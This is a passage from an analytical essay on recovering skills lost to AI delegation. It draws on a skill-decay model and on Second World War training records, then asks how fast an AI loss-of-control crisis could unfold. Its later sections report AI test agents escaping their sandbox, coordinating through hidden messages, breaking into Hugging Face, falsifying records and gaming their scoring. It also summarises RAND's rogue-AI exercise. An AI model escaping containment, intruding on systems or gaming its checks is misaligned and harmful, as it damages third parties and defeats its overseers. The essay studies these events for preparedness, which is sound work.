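- ε is a small number, normally 0.01, that lets people start learning when they have no skill at all.

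The first half of the equation describes learning. People learn faster when they do more of the work and when they already have some skill to build on. They learn more slowly as they approach full competence, because 1 − H shrinks. The second half describes forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. These are reasonable assumptions for a simple model.

If people have lost the skill completely and then stop using AI, H and D are both 0, so capability initially grows at a rate of αε. Park and colleagues conclude that recovery takes about 1/(αε). With their standard values of α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, they estimate that reaching half of full capability takes about 2,000 time units.

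The mistake is to treat the starting speed as if it lasted. By the time people have regained 10% of full capability, the same equation has them learning about ten times as fast as at the start, and at 50% about 25 times as fast. With D at 0, the equation has an exact solution for the time from no skill to half:

time to half capability = ln((1 + 2ε)/ε) ÷ (α(1 + ε))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For ε = 0.01 this gives ln(102)/(1.01α), or about 4.6/α, whereas 1/(αε) is 100/α. With α = 0.05, people need about 92 time units to reach half capability rather than 2,000.

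Elsewhere in the same paper, Park and colleagues report a recovery time of 77.8 units for ε = 0.01, which contradicts the 2,000. They probably simulated people who start with 1% of full capability instead of none, since the exact solution then gives a recovery time close to 77.8. The logarithm also makes recovery much less sensitive to ε than they suggest. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies 1/(αε) by ten but lengthens recovery by only about half.

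The claim about centuries is also weak. At the paper's standard forgetting rate of β = 0.03, complete delegation takes about 154 time units to reduce capability from 100% to 1%. If those units add up to ten years, people who then stopped using AI would return to 50% capability in about five years and 90% in about eight. That is far too slow for an acute crisis but similar to the length of an ordinary training pipeline.

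Park and colleagues also fit the equation to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and get α = 0.013. If time is in years, as the size of the fitted decline implies, recovery from nothing to half capability would take about 350 years. But the forgetting rate from the same fit is so low that people would lose only about 4% of their skill after a decade of complete delegation. The fitted α also cannot be the speed at which people learn, because children start with no mathematics and the average 15-year-old in 2003 had reached a capability of 0.64 on the paper's own scale.

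It also matters what they mean by removing AI. Their simulated AI failures set delegation to zero for only one time step. For their graph of recovery after AI removal, they do not state whether delegation stays at zero. If it does, the equation has capability rising from any level below 1, so nobody can remain stuck. People can get stuck only because of a second equation, which lets delegation grow again:

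dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability, γ is how strongly people respond when the AI is better than they are, δ is social pressure, and D̄ is the average level of delegation among the people around them. While a capable AI is available, people who are trying to relearn a skill keep handing the work back to it. This is a reasonable concern for gradual disempowerment, where nothing forces anyone to stop delegating. It matters much less in a crisis where people have already switched the AI off.

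Much of the model's close fit to PISA scores may simply reflect that countries with high scores tend to go on having high scores. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 results from 15 countries, and it does better than the alternatives on a measure that penalises extra parameters. But three shared parameters cannot account for the difference between Finland and Indonesia, so the model must start each country at its own level. Park and colleagues count 15 such starting levels as parameters in a rival model but not in their own. The test also uses rates of internet adoption for D, and its data end in 2022, before chatbots were in common use.

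The average for OECD countries, most of them rich, fell from 500 to 472 between 2003 and 2022. Seventeen of those 28 points were lost between the 2018 and 2022 tests, when the pandemic closed schools. Park and colleagues reply that the decline began before the pandemic and was steeper where more people used the internet, but they accept that this does not show internet use caused it.

Park and colleagues' estimates of forgetting rates are also rough. Each rests on a single figure for lost skill, and the figures measure different things. The Polish colonoscopy figure compares the same doctors before and after AI arrived, while the figure from a school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues compares students who had used AI with students who had not. The navigation figure is inferred from a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory. For pilots, Park and colleagues treat a 38% failure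 rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill over an assumed 20 years, but the share of people who fail a test is a poor measure of how much each person has forgotten. They say that the evidence supports the model's decay rates but not its prediction of a sudden collapse, which they describe as a hypothesis. The same caution should apply to their case for compulsory practice without AI. The model is not good evidence that a lost skill would take centuries to recover.

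### Lapsed experts and people who never learned

Park and colleagues' model usefully distinguishes individuals who retain some memory of a skill (ε = 0.25) from an institution that has lost it (ε = 0.01). Recovery takes 28 time units in the first case and 78 in the second. The real difference may be larger, since the returning controllers relearned their jobs six to nine times as fast as recruits learned them.

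Only people who once had a skill can benefit from savings when relearning it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using existing skills from forming new ones, and argues that current data on AI use reveal much more about the former. An experienced programmer who works with AI may produce excellent code for years, while a beginner produces similar-looking code but learns little. An employer who measures only output would not notice the beginner's lack of skill until the AI was gone.

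Some evidence suggests that fewer beginners are getting the chance to learn. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites payroll data showing that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms has risen by 6% to 12%. AI may not be the only cause. The paper also describes a ten-week experiment with 32 students learning a web-programming tool, in which those who relied more on AI tended to gain less skill. This is a correlation in a small group, and weaker students may have relied on AI because they were struggling.

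People can still acquire a skill when they learn with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The study used past records of only six doctors, so ordinary differences between them could explain the result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also notes that nobody has shown AI to be eroding learning at scale.

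But if beginners did stop learning a job, the workforce would gradually lose its relearning savings as trained workers retired. In a hypothetical profession, careers last 40 years, ages are evenly spread and the number of workers stays constant. From a given year, AI does all the work, and new entrants never learn to do it unaided. Lapsed experts need six months to relearn the job, as the controllers did by their managers' account, and everyone else needs three years to learn it.

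| Years since beginners stopped learning | Workers who once had the skill | Workers who never had it | Average time to learn or relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 25% | 13.5 months |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 21 months |
| 30 | 25% | 75% | 28.5 months |
| 40 | None | All | 36 months |

After 20 years, half the workforce could still be ready within six months, which might be enough to keep essential services going. After 40 years, nobody could be ready in less than three years. These figures are optimistic because they assume that there are always enough instructors and that experts' head start in relearning doesn't shrink over decades. The instructors would have to be lapsed experts, who would need to relearn the job before teaching it, and fewer of them would remain each year. Recalling retired people could give the profession perhaps another ten years.

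## How far did the Second World War shorten training and production?

The three years that a beginner needs in that example is a peacetime figure, and a defender of the reversibility argument can reply that a frightened country would find a faster way. The best evidence for this comes from the United States in the Second World War. It put millions of people into factory jobs new to them, trained nearly 200,000 Army pilots, and increased its monthly aircraft production about 36-fold in just over four years. It also cut some training to a small fraction of its usual length.

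### Lens grinders

In 1940, American arsenals and navy yards urgently needed 350 qualified lens grinders. *The TWI Facilitator's Guide* explains that government employment offices could not find them and that an apprenticeship took about five years. The problem went to Training Within Industry (TWI), which the National Defense Advisory Commission had just set up to help defence contractors train their own workers.

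TWI's staff found that the work consisted of twenty operations. According to *How to Quickly Multiply Skilled Workers*, a consultant's account of the case, only a few of these required precision, although employers had assumed that a grinder had to master all twenty to be qualified. A factory could therefore keep its experienced grinders on the precise work and teach beginners the rest. Training time fell from 60 months to less than four, according to the manufacturing site AllAboutLean's summary of TWI's final report.

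TWI developed this approach into a general method called Job Instruction. A supervisor wrote down the steps of a job and the "key points" that decided whether each step went well. The supervisor then demonstrated the job, had the learner do it while explaining it back, and checked the results less and less often. TWI taught the method to supervisors in groups of ten over five two-hour sessions, and each supervisor could then train many others. TWI's bulletin *Management and Skilled Supervision* estimated that over twenty million Americans were doing important jobs that were relatively new to them.

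The 60-month and four-month figures measure different things, so they don't show a fifteenfold increase in the speed of learning. An apprentice could make a lens from start to finish after five years, while a wartime worker could do part of the job after four months, in a factory where other people did the rest. The comparison also comes from TWI's own account of its success.

Dividing the work was still useful, because the navy was short of lenses and didn't need all-round lens grinders to make them. Much of the urgent work in an AI crisis might also be easier to divide than people expect. But TWI relied on experts both to identify the hard operations and to perform them.

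The same approach also suited other wartime trades. Training Within Industry's *More Production Through Training* lists a published example on arc welding in a shipyard, where a beginner could start with easy, flat seams and leave the awkward ones to experienced welders.

### Engineers and doctors

Congress also paid for training outside the factories. In June 1940 it appropriated $15 million to open public vocational schools for short summer courses in defence occupations, the Social Security Administration reported at the time. The government then funded short college-level courses at engineering schools to relieve a shortage of engineers with specialised training, according to the U.S. Office of Education's wartime bulletin *Engineering, Science, and Management War Training*. In 1940–41, 144 institutions took part at a cost of about $6.1 million, and the programme later expanded to science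 and management.

These courses trained people for particular jobs and did not turn beginners into engineers in a few months. At Clarkson, a college in northern New York, applicants needed only a high-school education, and the courses covered only the subjects that industry considered necessary. This approach was sensible because the country already had plenty of engineers to design and supervise the work.

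Medical schools could not narrow their courses in the same way, since a doctor has to recognise many different illnesses. Instead, most American schools taught through the summer and fitted four academic years into about three calendar years. Four years of nine months' teaching come to 36 months, the same as three years without a long holiday, so students graduated a year earlier without learning any faster.

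### Pilots

The fullest record concerns Army pilots. *Individual Training of Flying Personnel*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, reports that cadets trained for twelve months in the 1920s and 1930s. The Air Corps cut the course to nine months in July 1939 and seven in May 1940. Shortly after Pearl Harbor, it cut the course to 27 weeks, about half the earlier twelve months, with nine weeks for each of three stages in which cadets flew progressively more powerful aircraft.

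Cadets' flying hours, however, fell by only about 15%. The primary stage went from 65 hours in the air to 60, the basic stage from 100 to between 70 and 75, and the advanced stage from 75 to 70. The schools shortened training mainly by flying more hours each week. This fits the evidence from air traffic control that a government can remove delays from training much more easily than it can remove practice.

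New pilots were also not ready to fight when they earned their wings. By May 1944 a bomber pilot trained for about 62 weeks: 10 in preflight school, 30 in flight training, 10 learning to handle a bomber and about 12 with a crew. The Army had to spend some of the time it saved in the main course on later training. Until the autumn of 1942, only pilots with at least a year's flying experience could move on to bombers. When the Army began sending recent graduates instead, it had to double the length of the bomber course.

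Many recruits also waited months to start training. In December 1942, about 93,000 men were waiting for classification and training, and many had been waiting for six or seven months, roughly as long as the flying course itself. The Army later sent recruits to college for up to five months, mainly to hold the backlog, according to the official history. Published course lengths leave out such delays, which matter a great deal in a crisis.

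Even so, the Army's schools graduated 193,440 pilots between July 1939 and August 1945. More than 124,000 others, almost 40% of those who entered, failed the course or died during it. Many who failed then trained as bombardiers or navigators.

Bombardiers are a particularly good example for the reversibility argument. Before 1940 the Air Corps had no specialised school for them, and its few bombardiers learned on the job. By the end of the war its schools had trained more than 45,000, and the course initially took only twelve weeks. A country can evidently create a large skilled workforce where hardly any existed. But preparation took over a year, from the opening of the instructor course in July 1940 to the first teaching of students in specialised schools in late 1941.

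| Training | Before | During the war | Main source of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens grinder | About 5 years | Under 4 months | Each beginner learned only part of the trade |
| Engineer | Degree of about 4 years | Short courses | Much narrower content |
| Doctor | 4 academic years | About 3 calendar years | Teaching through the summer |
| Army pilot, up to wings | 12 months | 27 weeks at the shortest | More flying each week, and somewhat less in total |
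| Bombardier | On-the-job training | 12 weeks, later 18 or more | A new specialised course |

### Liberty ships and the learning curve

Shipyard workers seem to have become much faster during the war. Liberty ships were cargo ships built to a standard design for the US Maritime Commission. Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of them in four years, according to a 1999 draft of the economist Peter Thompson's study of the programme. The yards built much of each ship away from the berth where they assembled and launched it, which freed the berth sooner.

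The first Liberty ship took about eight months to build in 1941. By 1943, according to *Liberty Ships Part 3* on the history blog Naval Gazing, a ship took about 85 days and the yards delivered an average of 3.4 a day. The two build times may not be measured from the same point in construction, but the improvement was clearly large. The yards could deliver a ship about every seven hours because they had about 290 under construction at once, but a new order still took months to fill.

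Economists and engineers describe this kind of improvement with a learning curve. In its usual form:

hours for the nth unit = hours for the first unit × n^(−b)

Here b measures how quickly the hours fall as people gain experience. Each time the total number built doubles, the hours per unit are multiplied by 2^(−b). If b is about 0.32, each doubling cuts those hours by about 20%. If the first ship took 100,000 hours, the second would take 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. After ten doublings, the 1,024th ship would take about 10,700 hours.

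Records of the B-24, a four-engined bomber, allow the same calculation with real figures. *The Production Record*, another chapter of the Air Forces' official history, reports that the Consolidated Vultee plant in San Diego needed 24,800 hours of labour per airframe in January 1943 and 14,500 a year later. The Army Air Forces' *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of statistical tables, shows that the plant had built 1,299 B-24s by the end of 1942 and 3,644 by the end of 1943. Its cumulative output grew 2.8-fold, or by about one and a half doublings, while the hours per airframe fell by 42%. This gives b ≈ 0.52, a saving of about 30% per doubling.

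But a curve that fits the numbers does not show that workers' experience caused the improvement. Aircraft manufacturers were also installing moving assembly lines and precision tools during these years, and better equipment can save labour even if workers learn nothing.

Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, tested this with archival records of the shipyards' investment and the quality of their ships. His estimates of learning changed when he included the new investment data, and part of the productivity gain came from lowering quality. In his 1997 draft, he examines Calship, one of the largest yards, where output per worker rose along with capital per worker and the likelihood that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew.

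Thompson's findings are consistent with some real learning, but they make the Liberty ships weaker evidence about how fast people can acquire skills, because part of the improvement depended on equipment that someone had to order, build and install.

Even if experience explained all of it, the learning curve would offer little help early in a crisis. Efficiency on the curve depends on the number of units produced rather than the days passed, so people have to do the work slowly many times before they become efficient. The shipyard in the invented example above becomes more than nine times as efficient only after building a thousand ships.

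### Willow Run

Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, shows how slow this early period could be. Ford was perhaps the world's most famous mass producer, and it planned a complete assembly line for the B-24 from the start. Its output can be compared with that of Consolidated Vultee's San Diego plant, which was already making the same aircraft.

| B-24s accepted by the military | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
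|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, Willow Run | 24 | 1,291 | 3,991 |
| Consolidated Vultee, San Diego | 1,123 | 2,345 | 2,450 |

Ford had trouble adapting its methods to aircraft, started production later than most manufacturers, and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it originally sought. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, from The Henry Ford museum, describes continual classroom training on site, but also continual changes to the B-24's design, each of which required slow and expensive alterations to the assembly line.

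*Delay In Willow Run Production* (Northern Advocate, February 1943) reported that senators investigating the bomber plant blamed its delays on design changes and a shortage of workers. The plant employed about 30,000 people, and more than 10,000 had left since the previous summer, half of them for the armed forces. Ford's president, Edsel Ford, expected the plant to make 20 bombers a day by the end of 1943, but it averaged about eleven a day in 1944.

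Ford's Willow Run plant eventually succeeded, and in 1944 it made far more B-24s than the San Diego plant did. Ford had time to catch up because other factories supplied the Air Forces in the meantime. A society that had to restart essential work with no experienced producer still operating would have to get through a start-up period like Willow Run's in 1942 without that supply.

The shortage of managers lasted longer than the shortage of riveters. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 five years later. *The Production Record* cites a study which found that the time companies needed to expand their management and make it work was one of the main limits on the speed of the whole expansion. Dividing a job into simple steps makes it easier to learn but creates more work for the people who coordinate the steps.

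The same chapter says that the new wartime workforce "probably could never have been trained in time, if at all" in the skills that aircraft factory workers had needed in 1939. The factories succeeded by changing the work so that most people did not need those skills.

### What the speed cost

According to the aviation historian Tillman (2011), 52,651 Army aircraft accidents in the continental United States killed 14,903 people between December 1941 and August 1945, or about eleven a day. Mireles (2024), in *Fatal Army Air Forces Aviation Accidents in the United States, 1941-1945*, counts more than 15,530 deaths and notes that the Army lost more aircraft in these accidents than in combat against Japan.

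These figures include more than trainees killed by hasty teaching. RealClearHistory's *Sobering Stats* (2019) attributes nearly 15,000 deaths to training accidents, but Tillman's almost identical total covers all Army flying in the country, and Mireles includes transport flights. The death rate among student pilots is a better guide. It rose from 13 per 1,000 before the war to 20 per 1,000 during it, according to Time's *Death in Training*, a wartime report of official figures. Faster aircraft and less experienced staff probably contributed, along with the shorter course. The government thought the Air Forces had done well to keep the increase so small.

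The Army's shorter course also left gaps in pilots' skills. Nine weeks of basic training were not enough to teach both the fundamentals of flying and the use of instruments, which pilots need at night and in cloud. When the schools put more time into the fundamentals in 1943, combat units complained that new pilots were weak at flying on instruments and in formation. In 1944 the schools lengthened basic training by a week and spent more of it on instruments.

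Better teaching also helped. In 1943 the Army adopted a more accurate method of instrument flying from the Navy, set up a special school for instructors, and found a substantial improvement in its graduates over the following year. So the speed of a course and its quality do not always conflict. But after Japan surrendered, the Army lengthened each stage to fifteen weeks, returning the training to about its 1930s length. Presumably it thought the wartime course taught less.

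Aircraft factories made a similar compromise. Stopping an assembly line for every improvement would have reduced output too much, so manufacturers built standard models that often needed further work before they were ready for combat. The government opened 28 modification centres during the war to do some of that work, and they employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Naval Gazing attributes the cracks in the Liberty ships mainly to design flaws, together with poor welding, and says that small design changes largely solved the problem. Engineers could make those changes because they were able to study the ships that had failed and then alter the next ones.

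### From the first plans to peak output

The best individual courses took weeks or months, but the whole effort took years. *The Foundations of a War Training Program*, also from the official history, dates the Air Corps' expansion plans to the autumn of 1938. The timeline below counts from October that year.

| Date | Months since October 1938 | Event | Military aircraft accepted that month |
|---|---|---|---|
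| July 1939 | 9 | The Air Corps first shortens pilot training | No figure |
| January 1940 | 15 | Monthly production figures begin | 255 |
| August 1940 | 22 | The government sets up TWI | 543 |
| December 1941 | 38 | The United States enters the war | 2,464 |
| November 1942 | 49 | Production first passes half its eventual peak | 4,815 |
| December 1943 | 62 | The number of student pilots peaks at over 74,000 | 8,781 |
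| March 1944 | 65 | Aircraft production peaks | 9,086 |

Production peaked nearly five and a half years after the first plans. The country may not have been trying seriously in 1938, and might have moved faster with more urgency. Measured from January 1940, production still took 34 months to reach half its peak and 50 months to reach the peak.

The months after Pearl Harbor are a fairer test of what sudden urgency can do. Factories delivered 2,464 aircraft in December 1941, 2,971 in January and 3,468 in March, so output rose by about a fifth in one month and two-fifths in three. That is fast for a large industry, but it was possible only because the factories had spent the previous two years expanding and had already increased their output almost tenfold. A crisis of a few weeks would have ended before the increase made much difference.

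On this evidence, a determined country could rebuild most of the skilled workforces it needed within about two to five years, much faster than critics of delegation sometimes fear. This is also strong evidence that lost skills can be recovered. But the wartime timescales are still too long for an acute crisis, which would end before trainees finished even the four-month course for part of a lens grinder's job.

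### What an AI crisis might lack

The United States had more than three years between its first plans and its entry into the war. In that time it could watch the fighting in Europe, debate what it needed, and make early mistakes without serious consequences. Some kinds of AI failure might come with similar warning, for instance if smaller incidents happened first and governments took them seriously. But if people first learned of the danger when essential systems stopped working, they would start roughly where the Air Corps was in 1938, with far less time to prepare.

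American factories and training equipment kept working throughout the war. Almost no fighting reached the mainland, the power stayed on, and companies could order machine tools from other companies. Even so, the Army's flying schools were short of suitable aircraft until after 1943. A loss-of-control crisis could disrupt the simulators, communications and supply chains that people would need for training. Switching off a dangerous AI system might itself interrupt them.

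Experienced people were also available to teach. Training Within Industry's *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant* describes how the Wright Corporation prepared for a new engine factory. Its main plant in Paterson, New Jersey, had grown from 2,900 workers in 1936 to 18,000 in 1941, so it had thousands of people who knew how to make engines. The preflight schools had more difficulty. They hired high-school and college teachers, some of whom knew almost nothing about the subjects they had to teach, and gave them lessons alongside veteran instructors. That is practical for mathematics, which many people know, but it would not work for a job that nobody had done unaided for thirty years.

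Narrow tasks might be easier to arrange. A crisis team could divide up the work of running a water supply as TWI divided up lens grinding, and manuals or older staff might help it decide which parts were simple. But wartime factories could employ beginners who understood only one operation because engineers understood the whole aircraft. In an AI crisis, people may already have delegated to AI both the routine work and the judgement, including decisions about how the tasks fit together.

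Countries at war also accepted a great deal of failure. The Army let almost 40% of its student pilots fail because it had more applicants than places, and it accepted hundreds of deaths a month because it expected slower training to lead to more deaths. People in an AI crisis might make similar choices, so this is perhaps the condition most likely to hold. How much failure they could tolerate would depend on the job. A student pilot's mistake usually killed a few people at most, and the flying school was open again the next day. A trainee grid operator's mistake could cause a blackout that also stops other trainees from learning by shutting down their training site.

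## How fast would an AI loss-of-control crisis unfold?

The Army's twelve-week bombardier course would be far too slow for a crisis that ended in two weeks, but quick enough for one that lasted a year. Nobody has yet observed an AI catastrophe from start to finish, so the length of a real crisis is hard to estimate. The best evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running programs, broke into another company's computers before their developer noticed. Policy exercises and rough estimates of how fast an AI system could grow are weaker evidence, but they cover more dangerous situations.

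### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well AI agents running on its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the agents in a closed environment meant to keep them apart from each other and off the open internet, but they found a way to leave each other messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI attributes the intrusion to the agents' attempts to solve the tests.

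The agents' attack was a real but short loss of control. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the shared message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

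The timeline below follows OpenAI's report, except for the first and last recorded actions. Those come from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes the first known file to an internal store that OpenAI provided for downloading software |
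| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message there for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet; around this time, a team at OpenAI sees some of the messages and disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the store; responders find that agents had gained administrator control, and take it offline |
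| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract internal data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, early | Agents have wide access to Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
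| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert and begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in it |

### How long each side took to respond

The agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first command on one server to administrator-level control over several groups of servers. Hugging Face then had to remove them, and OpenAI had to realise that the agents were its own.

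| Interval | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents gain wide access | First command, 11 July | Early on 12 July | Under 13 hours |
| Hugging Face contains the intrusion | First data extracted, 11 July | Last recorded action, 13 July | About 2.4 days |
| OpenAI recognises its agents' role | First data extracted, 11 July | 20 July | About 9 days |
| OpenAI begins to stop the tests after its last alert | 12:03 on 19 July | 17:37 on 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |
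| OpenAI shuts down the last version found of the model family behind the attack | 19 July | 29 July | 10 days |

*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that the agents spent "roughly two and a half days" inside its infrastructure. Hugging Face's staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials without knowing whose AI they were dealing with. The company still did not know which model was responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. A victim can therefore sometimes shorten its response lag by skipping attribution. But removing the agents from Hugging Face did not stop them elsewhere, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

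The 2.4 days probably make containment look easier than it was. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process ended them. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's records by the IT firm noze, gives 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

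Hugging Face could also have reacted sooner. Its security tools picked up signs of the intrusion, but the system did not rate them serious enough to call anyone in, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026). The busiest day of the intrusion was a Saturday. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone on staff within minutes on any day, which might save many hours next time.

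OpenAI took longer to attribute the attack than Hugging Face took to contain it, although OpenAI had the agents' records on its own computers. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced because of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, which neither had enough information to work out alone.

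OpenAI was much quicker once it took an alert seriously. On 19 July it began to stop the tests within six hours. But in that time the agents took control of one of the machines running their test environment, read 956 stored secrets, and finished their assigned task three minutes before anyone started to shut them down.

These people all had the skills they needed already. Hugging Face's engineers knew their own network, and OpenAI employs some of the world's leading AI specialists. If either company had first needed to train someone for even a week, the agents would have finished long before the training ended.

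### Twelve weeks of missed warnings

The intrusion took days, but it followed nearly twelve weeks of smaller incidents, from the first known file on 20 April to the first data taken from Hugging Face on 11 July. That is about as long as the bombardier course. A defender of the reversibility argument could reasonably say that a fast crisis may begin slowly, giving people time to prepare.

The events of the twelve weeks may not all be connected. Some agents used Hugging Face accounts without permission in May, and OpenAI has found no evidence linking this activity to the July attack. The earlier and later message boards are probably connected in some way, though. OpenAI reports that agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet through the store when it trained the ones that set up the July board.

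More importantly, OpenAI did not use the time. The alert of 27 June led its responders to the right test and to the message board, but the on-call staff let the test continue. On 5 July, responders found a much more serious problem: agents had taken administrator control of the software store. They shut the store down, rebuilt it, blocked the known weakness and reported it to the software's maker. The repair was competent, but the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped that the agents were cooperating. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

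OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It lost 22 days, from 27 June to 19 July, mainly because it misjudged what it had seen. More skilled workers or faster training would not have helped much with that. People can use a slow build-up to relearn skills only if they recognise that it is happening.

A year earlier, the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that nobody had set clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and that there was no agreement on which warning signs matter most. It recommended that developers write rules for escalating an incident and practise using them.

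OpenAI is now writing such rules, including who may pause a system and which behaviour requires escalation. If the rules work, OpenAI's next response should be faster than its response in July 2026. But future delays could be longer if agents become better at breaking into systems or avoiding notice.

### How long it takes to understand an AI's aims

People may also want to know what an AI is trying to do before they choose a response. In the Hugging Face case, working this out took weeks. In its account of 27 July, Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tests. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the tests were scored, so that they could trick the scoring system. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and already believed that no legitimate answer existed.

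After the attack was over, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' activity, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was too much text for them to read, so they used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis, and they warn that the AI made mistakes they may not have caught. The Decoder reported that METR has acknowledged a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months.

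In an acute crisis, people would have to act on a rough guess about the AI's aims. That may be acceptable if the response is the same whatever the AI wants, as when Hugging Face cut off the intruders. It is much harder to make a decision that depends on its aims, such as whether to negotiate.

### How little a contained incident proves

The intrusion did little lasting damage. The only customer content the agents reached at Hugging Face was five datasets connected with the tests. When an agent used commands that could have destroyed something in the company's cloud systems, it ran them only as simulations. A Hugging Face engineer told Fortune's Emily Forlini that he keeps coming back to this detail, and that in his view the agent was not trying to break things (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

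The 13 hours are good evidence that agents can spread quickly through one company's network, but poor evidence of how quickly agents could cause a national blackout or a famine, because these agents did not try to cause either. The incident is also a single case, and people know so much about it because it was unusually serious. Quieter incidents that staff stopped in minutes would receive far less attention.

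The test conditions were unusual too. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it believes the safeguards in its products would have detected the activity. The agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, so it could stop them once it decided to. An AI system running on machines its developer did not control would be harder to stop.

However, the agents made little effort to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to falsify records, but in the cases they saw, the purpose was to fool the automated scoring system. If OpenAI needed nine days to recognise agents like these, it might need longer to recognise a system that was trying to hide.

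Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, classify losses of control by severity and persistence. The Hugging Face intrusion belongs towards the mild end of their scale, because people contained it and repaired most of the damage within weeks. Both measures are separate from speed, since a loss of control can be over in an afternoon without doing permanent harm, and one that takes ten years to develop could be impossible to reverse.

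### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Exercises let people practise for crises worse than any that have happened. In 2025, RAND ran a two-hour game called Robot Insurgency four times, each with different players. They played senior American officials who had to advise the president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

The game begins with a huge cyberattack on computer-controlled machines, including vehicles, drones, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents did it. By then the agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

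The week was scripted, so it does not measure how long attribution would take. OpenAI's nine days make a week seem plausible, though a government facing such an attack would put far more effort into finding the cause than OpenAI put into a breach at another company. But a real attack might be harder to attribute, since governments would also have to consider hostile states and criminals.

If China was behind the attack, the players wanted to treat it as an act of war and respond forcefully. If terrorists were behind it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down computer networks. They could not prepare for a conflict with China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so until they knew the cause, they risked making the crisis worse.

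Some measures made sense in every case. Players wanted to protect the computers that run essential services, isolate data centres the attackers might have entered, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Officials could start on these before they had finished attributing the attack, which would shorten the response lag.

But the players found they lacked much of what they needed. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable, how to switch off particular ones without switching off everything, or whether a coordinated shutdown was even possible. They wanted secure communications, backup systems for essential services, and a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly. They also wanted a plan, which they thought the government had not yet worked out. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they did in the second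 half of the game.

Little of this is about relearning jobs, but some of it depends on people's skills. A manual backup for a water system is useful only if someone can still operate it. The government would also need staff who can examine an AI system, and players observed that most people who can do this work for private companies. Borrowing them in an emergency would be much faster than training new people.

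These findings come from a few short discussions. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The designers chose a scenario in which the AI spreads rapidly, so the game is useful for finding gaps in a response but provides no independent evidence that a crisis would move that fast.

### How quickly could an AI system copy itself?

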